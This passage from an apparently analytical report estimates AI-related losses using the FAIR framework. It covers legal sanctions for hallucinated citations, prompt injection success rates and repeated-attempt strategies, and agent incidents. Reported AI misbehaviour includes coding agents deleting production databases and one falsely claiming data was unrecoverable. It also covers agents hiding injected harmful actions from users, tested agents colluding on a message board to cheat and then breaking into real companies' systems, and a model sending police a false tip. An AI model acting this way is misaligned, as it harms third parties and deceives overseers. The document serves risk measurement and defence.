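An analyst therefore shouldn't enter the amount demanded in a lawsuit as the severity of a loss. The musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 after a Google summary falsely described him as a sex offender, but he dropped the suit in July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statements about Walters had not believed or relied on them.

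When a claim is strong, the amount paid may never become public. PPC Land quotes Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, who expects companies with a weak defense to settle. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 and then took him on as an adviser. For a pending case like Wolf River's, a range would be a better estimate than any single figure. It would start at Google's legal costs and assign separate probabilities to a settlement and to an award.

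### Court decisions on hallucinated material

The best public record of what hallucinations cost comes from lawyers and litigants who cited invented cases in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, began collecting court decisions about these filings in April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fake citations.

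The collection has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The July 2025 count comes from MPR News (2025), the next two from Charlotin's page, the October count from Vaquill, and the latest from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

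The total can only rise, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse. The number of decisions per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin told Robert that the decline is largely because AI models and tools have improved.

That is plausible, but some of the decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures imply that about 944 of the decisions now listed date from before 2026. In late January, the list had 912 decisions, at least 50 of which Charlotin dated to that month. So he has since added at least 80 decisions from before 2026, and the most recent quarters are likely to gain the most. Courts also take time to respond to a bad filing, so a decision in November may concern a model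 that a lawyer used in the spring.

### Who pays, and how much

Most of the people in these cases are not deployers. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 US decisions. In 885 of them (59%), the person responsible was representing themselves. Lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). Decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

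For an estimate of what a law firm might lose, only the decisions involving lawyers are relevant:

| US decisions involving lawyers, to October 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No dollar amount recorded | 429 | 73% |
| Less than $5,000 | 89 | 15% |
| $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |
| Total | 587 | 100% |

Among the 158 decisions with an amount, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites a New York judge who put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, which is consistent with that median. The article adds that courts have begun to order larger payments, so amounts from 2023 may be too low to use in a forecast.

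An analyst can use these amounts directly in a simulation. Whenever a simulated firm receives such a decision, the program gives it a 27% chance of having to pay and, if it does, picks one of the 158 recorded amounts at random. This avoids choosing a formula for the severity distribution, but it can never produce a sanction larger than the largest one recorded.

The 27% is probably too low, because a blank entry doesn't always mean nobody paid. Of the 50 decisions from January 2026 that Charlotin lists in one version of the database, only three have an amount. In two others, the court ordered a payment, but the entry doesn't give the sum. Warnings were the most common outcome.

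The amounts also combine fines with other costs. According to Vaquill, the penalty in *Couvrette* was $15,500, and the remaining $94,700 or so covered the other side's legal fees. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025, two law firms had to pay $31,100. Charlotin breaks this down into $26,100 to reimburse the other side for the cost of the court-appointed official handling the dispute, and $5,000 for its lawyers. Fines and reimbursements are both losses to a firm, but reimbursements depend on how much work the fake citations caused and could be far higher in a large commercial case.

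The lawyers' response after an error is discovered also affects the amount. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if counsel had been "more forthcoming". In *Lacey*, the lawyers' candor spared them individual sanctions, though their firms still had to pay. A firm can therefore reduce severity by deciding in advance how to respond to an error, without changing the model or the way lawyers use it.

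The most expensive outcomes may have no recorded dollar amount. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 decisions involving lawyers included a professional sanction. Thomas Neusom, a Florida lawyer, received a one-year suspension from practice in a federal district, and Charlotin lists no monetary penalty. Such a suspension would cost a lawyer who earned $150,000 a year from cases in that district 50 times the median monetary sanction, but a simulation based only on recorded amounts would count it as zero.

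### What the decisions leave out

The database is enough to estimate a rough severity distribution for court-ordered payments, but not their frequency, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers prepared with AI. The rise from 14 decisions to 207 could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious judges, or Charlotin's having started to collect decisions in 2025. The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret without knowing how much lawyers used AI.

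For the same reason, the data cannot show which tools are riskiest. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common tool named in the rest, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers, so buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the risk.

Whether noticing an error prevents a loss depends on who notices it. A firm loses a few minutes if a colleague finds a fake case before filing, but it may lose money, its standing with the court, or the case itself if the judge finds it. In *Couvrette*, the court dismissed the claims and ordered payment. A client who loses a case this way may leave the firm or sue it, and the amounts that Charlotin records include neither loss.

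Under the rule for small costs, the cost of checking answers also belongs in the firm's operating budget rather than its loss estimate. Suppose the hypothetical law firm spends three minutes verifying each of its 20,000 answers, and a lawyer's time costs it $150 an hour. Checking then takes 1,000 hours and costs $150,000 a year. If the firm stopped checking to save this money, more of its 3,400 hallucinated answers would reach a judge, and its past sanctions would no longer be a guide to the next year's.

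## Prompt injection: attack success rates and the number of attacks

A legal research tool invents cases without anybody wanting it to. Prompt injection requires an attacker who decides to act, so FAIR fits it much better than it fits hallucination. Each attack is a threat event, and the nearest published measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed in a test. The FAIR product then becomes

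loss-event frequency = attacks per year × attack success rate × share of successful attacks that cost money

The last factor is needed because testers count an attack as successful when the model does what the attacker wanted, whether or not a company would lose money. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

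Even with this factor, tests only loosely match real attacks, because a test uses a fixed set of attempts, while real attackers choose their targets, try again when they fail and adapt to what they learn.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated prompt injection attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, that chance is about 63% over 200 attempts.

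An analyst can treat either a single attempt or one attacker's whole campaign as the threat event, as long as the success rate is for the same unit. Suppose ten attackers a year each make 200 attempts on a hypothetical company. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the 2,000 attempts produce 10 successes a year. Each campaign has a 63% chance of at least one success, so 6.3 campaigns succeed a year, some of them more than once. Multiplying the 2,000 attempts by the 63% campaign rate would wrongly give 1,260 loss events.

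Real attempts are not independent. A success rate is an average over many tasks, and some of those tasks may not be vulnerable. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only 10%.

Published results for Anthropic's Claude models show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 includes figures for Claude Opus 5.

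| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |

The formula is roughly right for 10 or 15 attempts and much too high for 100 or more.

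Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an attack that has worked once is much more likely to work again. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected attacks through a public competition, where 0.5% to 1.3% of attempts on the Claude models succeeded. They later reran some of the successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, and at least half worked again.

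Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose a company has 1,000 assistants reading email, and an attack of this kind works 0.5% of the time. If the assistants respond independently, about five will follow the attacker's instruction, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. If they all respond alike, there is a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 follow it and a 99.5% chance that none do. The average number that follow it is five in both cases. As with the outdated returns policy, the whole mailing should count as one threat event.

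A model's susceptibility also depends on the attacker, as FAIR's split into threat capability and resistance strength implies, so it can rise as attackers improve. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan makes 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The original version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, since the attacker trains on the tasks it will face, while real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection each time they try.

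### What published success rates measure

The largest set of attempts comes from a 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). For most models, a selected subset of the attacks reached a success rate close to 100% within ten queries.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%, possibly because it is calculated from submissions rather than attempts. Participants could try repeatedly before submitting an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, which gives a success rate of 12.8%. A company that counts every suspicious email as an attack should use the rate per attempt, because most of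 those emails would never have been submitted for judging.

The success rate per attempt in Dziemian and colleagues' competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out many attacks that could cost a company money, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. A company may lose money paid to a stranger even if the model openly reports the payment, so for irreversible actions 16% is the better estimate of Gemini 2.5 Pro's susceptibility.

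Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability when the attacker gets a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A patient attacker may still do better than the average participant. The researchers took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both about five times the competition rate. An attacker who experiments privately and sends only what works should get results closer to these higher rates, and the private failures don't count as threat events for the company because it never sees them.

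The system cards that developers publish with their models are more recent. These are Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.1% | not given |
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | 15 | 1.0% | not given |
| Web browsing | 10 per task | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
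| Coding, original attacker | 200 per task | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per task | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |

The safeguards inspect incoming content for planted instructions and, in the browsing test, also block dangerous actions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of individual attack attempts succeeded when typed by a user, and 3.77% when hidden in material the agent reads.

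An analyst could therefore enter anything from 0.1% to 57% as the susceptibility of a single model and cite the developer as the source. The tests also rank models inconsistently. The original coding attacker succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1 (2.68% versus 9.26%), but the stronger attacker succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93% versus 56.87%).

When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A deployer therefore needs to know the attack success rate for the whole system as its employees or customers will use it, including its fallbacks, permissions and filters.

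### From attack tests to dollars

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (December 2025) turned attack success rates into expected losses in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*. They used a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to build a question-answering service that retrieved text from 100,000 lines of invented names and Social Security numbers. They then attacked the service with five classes of probe from Garak, an automated testing tool.

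Two of the five attack classes were prompt injection, one direct and one through retrieved text. A third covered attempts to extract personal data. The other two were "divergence", in which the attacker supplies text and tries to make the model repeat it, and "attack generation", in which a second model writes prompts designed to make the first one fail.

The researchers estimated each probability of success with Laplace's rule, (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. The rule avoids an estimate of zero when no attack succeeds. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, which gives an estimate of 51/52, or 98%.

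The simulation drew the cost of a successful attack from triangular distributions, which rise linearly from a minimum to a most likely value, then fall linearly to a maximum. The values came from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. For a leak of personal data, the minimum was $5,000, the most likely value $50,000 and the maximum $500,000. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of these three values, here $185,000. In each of 10,000 runs, success was random, and a cost was drawn only if the attack succeeded. The average for personal data was $181,223, close to 98% of $185,000.

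They then repeated the tests with three controls. Access control keeps documents from people who aren't allowed to see them. Redaction removes personal details from retrieved text before the model reads it. Guardrails, here NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, check the finished answer against a set of rules.

| Attack class | Successes without controls | Expected loss without controls | With access control | With redaction | With guardrails |
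|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | 50 of 50 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Injection through retrieved text | 160 of 160 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 of 500 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Divergence | 138 of 180 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | 1 of 25 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
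| Loss avoided per dollar spent | | | $9.83 | $5.97 | $0.05 |

The total of about $313,000 is the expected loss from one attack of each class. It is not an annual loss, because the experiment does not include a threat event frequency. Yet the researchers divide the loss avoided by a yearly control cost of $30,000, so their returns apply only to a company that faces exactly one attack of each class per year. Whether a control is worth buying depends on how often the attacks occur. Access control avoids $294,746 each time all five occur. If that happens once in ten years, it saves about $29,500 a year, slightly less than it costs. If it happens ten times a year, access control avoids $98 in losses for every dollar spent.

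Moulton and colleagues assigned every control the same $30,000 cost so that the returns would differ only because of the losses avoided. This is a fair test of effectiveness, but it can't show which control is the better purchase. If access control cost $60,000 a year and redaction cost $20,000, access control would return about $4.90 per dollar spent and redaction about $9.00, so redaction would rank first.

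The result for access control has a more serious problem, because the researchers modeled it by making the personal data unavailable to the retrieval system. The system can't leak records it can't reach, so the fall from 50 leaks to none follows from the setup. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of not connecting the data at all. A working access control has to let some people see the records, and an attacker who plants text in one of those people's email may be able to use their access. It is also hard to explain why removing the records stopped all 500 direct prompt injections, which should not have needed them.

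The five-cent return for guardrails comes from random variation in the simulation. Guardrails left the number of successful attacks unchanged in four classes and raised it from 138 to 143 in the fifth, so the expected loss should have risen by about $100. It fell by $1,456 instead because the losses with and without guardrails were averaged over different sets of 10,000 random draws.

The dollar amounts are also probably too high for most successful probes. The simulation assigns a cost of at least $5,000 to every leak, even though a probe can succeed by revealing a single invented record. It also adds together the losses from the five classes, although one real attack could inject an instruction through retrieved text and leak personal data, causing a single loss. A model that fails all 500 prompt injections is a poor guide to current models. But Moulton and colleagues publish all their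 inputs, so a company could replace the success rates and costs with its own and add the number of attacks it expects.

### How often attackers try

The number of attacks is the hardest input to find. The competitions and system cards count attempts by testers, and the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes to attract them. The researchers say their results are not real-world attack frequencies. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

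Disclosed flaws are another possible source for counting attacks, but a flaw can be disclosed without ever being used in one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the victim. Researchers found it, and the public catalog of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. In Natanzi and Tang's terminology, EchoLeak is a vulnerability, a weakness that somebody could exploit, while an attack is a deliberate act by an adversary. EchoLeak would have caused a loss event only if an attacker had used it against a company that was not yet protected, and the company had borne a cost as a result.

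Counting disclosures would measure how hard researchers are looking for flaws. The count could rise while losses fell, since a disclosure gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw. Dziemian and colleagues cite many demonstrations of indirect prompt injection on products in use. These prove that some real products are susceptible but, like disclosure counts, don't indicate how many attackers will try.

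Confirmed attacks would be better evidence, but victims may not notice an attack. The competition rewarded attacks that left no sign in the model's final answer, and participants produced thousands of them. The agent's activity log may record the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A company that discovers missing money or leaked records may never trace the loss to a planted instruction. The number of confirmed attacks is therefore a minimum, and a small number would be only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

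Even a confirmed loss may not appear in insurance data. Leung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether prompt injection counts as unauthorized access to a computer system under a standard cyber policy. If an insurer decides that it doesn't, the company's loss won't be recorded as a paid claim.

Frequency also depends on the other quantities in the formula. A company that lets its email assistant pay invoices gives attackers more to gain, so it may face more attacks as well as larger losses. Better defenses could reduce the number of attacks if attackers move on to other companies, although a mass mailing costs so little that attackers may not bother to choose targets.

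A deployer can estimate how often its system is attacked by using the safeguards it already runs. Suppose a company's detector flags 500 emails in a year, and staff find that 40 contain real injection attempts. The company then sends the system 100 harmless test injections, and the detector catches 80. Dividing 40 by 80% gives an estimate of 50 attacks a year, including 10 that the detector missed. This estimate is probably too low, because a skilled attacker's text is harder to detect than a test message. The company should also measure the attack success rate separately for messages the detector misses, since those are the ones its assistant will read.

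## Damage done by agents without an attacker

An agent can delete records or pay the wrong account even when nobody has planted an instruction for it to find. An agent misuse loss is a loss event in which an agent does damage with access that the company gave it, while no outside attacker is steering it. The damage can look the same whoever is at fault, but the causes differ:

| What happens | Hypothetical example | Closest existing label | Past losses to compare |
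|---|---|---|---|
| A user directs the agent to do harm | An employee about to quit has the agent delete a project | Insider act | Employee theft and sabotage |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Asked to fix a login problem, the agent deletes a database | Error, or possibly a cyber event | Outages and mistakes by IT staff |
| The agent correctly follows bad instructions | A manager types 90 days instead of 900, and the agent closes every account unused for 90 days | Human error | Clerical and professional mistakes |

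The agent that closes the accounts has done its job, so a test would show a failure rate of zero. A better model would prevent the loss only if it flagged the number as unusual and requested confirmation.

An analyst chooses which past losses to use as a comparison based on how the incident is labeled. How often sabotage happens depends on how many people with access hold a grudge, so records of employee crime are a reasonable start. For an agent that oversteps, losses caused by careless administrators are a better comparison. Records of cyberattacks suit neither case well. The frequency of cyberattacks depends on attackers, and much of their cost can come from leaked data, whereas the cost of a deletion is mostly lost business and rebuilding.

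Cyber insurance claims will also leave out many of these losses. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a non-cyber event. A low number of agent losses among cyber claims is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Zhu wants insurers to record AI-specific causes from the first claim, because otherwise these losses will be recorded only under general categories.

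Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are clear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Analysts could disagree about whether to blame the agent for inventing evidence or the instructions for leaving out forms. Recording both causes but counting one event would be sensible.

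### Counting an agent's work

A company could measure an agent's exposure in tasks, actions or hours of unattended work. Tasks are easy to count but vary widely in length. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, gives monitoring results per completion (one piece of model output). The model worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, the chance of at least one workaround would be about 0.05% in a task with five completions and 5% in a task with 500.

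The number of hours an agent works unattended shows how long it can go wrong before anybody steps in, but is a poor guide to sudden damage. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies.

Whichever unit the company chooses, it should give more weight to work in which the agent can change more:

weighted exposure = sum, over all permission levels, of (tasks at that level × weight for that level)

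Suppose an insurer measures exposure by giving each task a hypothetical weight of 1 if the agent can only read data and 500 if it can delete live data. A company with 10,000 read-only tasks then has an exposure of 10,000. If the agent can delete live data in 100 of those tasks, exposure rises to 59,900. With enough loss records, the insurer could replace these weights with the relative expected loss per task.

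The weight should reflect what the agent can do, even if no task requires it. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work that did not require deleting anything. A weight based on a log of its earlier actions would probably have been low, while one based on the credentials it could access would have been high.

### The same model with more authority

Zhu argues that insurers should ask what authority a company has given its AI, which systems the AI may modify and whose approval it needs, rather than just whether the company uses AI. Zhu's scale rises from assistants that only draft text to copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, then agents that act alone, groups of agents, and systems that control physical equipment.

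Authority can raise frequency because a mistake no longer needs a person to act on it before it costs money. It can raise severity because the agent can reach more valuable things. Here is a hypothetical model that performs 10,000 tasks a year and misjudges 1% of them, whatever access it has:

| Hypothetical figures, per year | Read-only access | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged tasks | 100 | 100 |
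| Minor losses | 5 at $2,000 each | 20 at $5,000 each |
| Permanent data losses | None | 0.2 at $1,000,000 each |
| Total loss events | 5 | 20.2 |
| Average severity | $2,000 | about $14,900 |
| Expected annual loss | $10,000 | $300,000 |

At the same failure rate, write access makes losses about four times as frequent and seven times as severe, so the expected annual loss is 30 times as large. If a person had to approve every deletion and stopped nine in ten of the bad ones, the expected loss with write access would fall to $120,000.

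An insurer that covered equal numbers of both deployments and multiplied average frequency by average severity would expect to lose about $106,000 per company. The true average is higher, at $155,000, because frequency and severity rise together here.

Zhu offers reasoning but no loss data, so the size of both effects is unknown. Companies might give broad permissions mainly to agents they have tested well and watch closely. Losses would then rise less steeply with authority than in the table. PocketOS is a counterexample, because nobody there meant to give the agent the authority it used.

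### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Gizmodo reports that Lemkin retrieved it himself, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

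The known losses are small. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and a review of the incident. His statement named no sum. Lemkin lost working time and vowed never to trust Replit again, so Replit may also have lost a customer. The loss could have been much larger if Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement and started to rebuild the data by hand.

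PocketOS's customers had more at stake. The company's founder, Crane, described the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written a little over 30 hours after the deletion. The agent had deleted the database and the backups stored with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane also contacted lawyers and expected weeks of work on billing.

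Railway, which hosted the database, then recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The apparent severity therefore depends on when a source was written. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But Crane's 30 hours were the time since the deletion, and by then customers were already working again from the old copy, with gaps. In August, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) still described the lost backups without mentioning the recovery. An analyst relying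 on either source could record a permanent data loss that did not happen.

Crane's post doesn't include a total cost. A hypothetical company in the same position might spend $15,000 on staff time, lawyers and refunds if it recovered its data within three days. If it never recovered the data and also lost 20 customers worth $6,000 each, the loss would be $135,000, nine times as much.

Such a company can't assume that a supplier will reimburse it. Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor, which makes the coding tool. Rosanes (2026) points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a developer may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access. Abdelwahab's account partly supports each side. The credential the agent found had the widest access Railway offers, and narrower ones existed, but Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

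In a FAIR analysis, both cases are evidence about susceptibility, because written instructions did not prevent either deletion. The Replit case also shows how low primary loss can be when a working backup exists. The PocketOS case is more useful for estimating secondary loss, because other businesses depended on the company's data. Neither case helps estimate threat event frequency, because neither includes a count of similar tasks that ended well.

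The chain for the hypothetical maintenance agent used an assumed one-in-ten chance that a deletion is permanent. Both real databases were recovered, but this would happen a quarter of the time even if half of all deletions were permanent. PocketOS's recovery also depended on its host, Railway, and for more than a day Crane did not know whether the data could be recovered. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, so the same mistake there should now cost less.

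### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and some of these disclosures include the number of runs examined. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Claims Journal.

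Anthropic's incidents occurred in security exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving a seventh run, and a much wider search then found no others as serious.

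The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The figures for OpenAI come from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

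| Count | Runs, transcripts or agents | Number involved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 43 runs | 9 | about 1 in 5 |
| OpenAI agents on the message board | about 1,200 agents | about 700 | about 7 in 12 |

The highest ratio is about 40 million times the lowest, and none is a failure rate that a deployer could use. BTW Media warns that a percentage based on the 141,006 runs would give false precision, because the runs differ in model, configuration and date. The wider search included many transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a second check. The OpenAI ratio has the opposite problem, since it describes agents that were already cheating.

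Loss estimates are more useful when they separate how often a dangerous situation arises from how often a model behaves badly in it. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. In FAIR terms, these rates are susceptibilities, and the threat event is the mistake that puts an agent in such a situation. Only the deployer can estimate how often it makes that mistake. Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulated results to the real world, and considers the behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

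Detection was slow. The earliest incidents in the July disclosure dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. If detection always takes three months, a count made at the end of the year will miss about a quarter of that year's events.

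Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, so an analyst who had filed the incidents under bad instructions in July would have had to reclassify them about six weeks later. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote, and the PocketOS agent's written "confession" deserves the same caution.

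The outside organizations were harmed first. In one incident the model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and in another, 15 outside systems ran a malicious package that the model had published. Claims Journal says the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents caused no reported damage, which is hard to reconcile with the deleted records unless "damage" means a published financial loss.

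The developers paid for much of the response. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, searched its records and notified the victims. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of model usage, at OpenAI's expense, to investigate the OpenAI incident. That figure covers only one part of the response, but dollar figures for such work are rare.

Responding to the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October almost certainly cost more than the damage they did. The actions included submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data, sometimes on US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, so an analyst who counted only direct damage would put the severity near zero. The Philadelphia police had marked the false homicide tip as spam and never investigated it, although they called the two-month delay in detecting and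 reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic nevertheless notified every government agency involved, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Many agents, few independent trials

About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they count as one loss event because the agents were sharing what they learned. More than 50 agents posted on the message board within hours of its first message, and once one agent had found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds used it within hours. Treating the agents as independent trials would put a margin of error of about three percentage points on the 58% that joined. That margin is too narrow, because a second week with the same agents might have produced no attack, or one that nearly all of them joined.

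Agents can fail in the same way without communicating. Four of Anthropic's seven runs used the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Each agent worked alone, and all four attacked the real company.

Statisticians can express this dependence as a correlation, ρ, between the results of any two agents. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For estimating a failure rate, n agents are then worth only this many independent trials:

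effective number of trials = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a hypothetical correlation of ρ = 0.1 between agents, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as ten independent trials. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number of trials can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

Varying the scenarios helps much more than repeating the same one. Suppose a company can do 1,000 test runs, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1 while different scenarios are independent. Running one scenario 1,000 times gives about as much information as ten independent trials, but running 100 scenarios ten times each gives as much as about 526. The same applies to operating records, since ten thousand successful password resets are little evidence of what an agent will do when a credential doesn't work.

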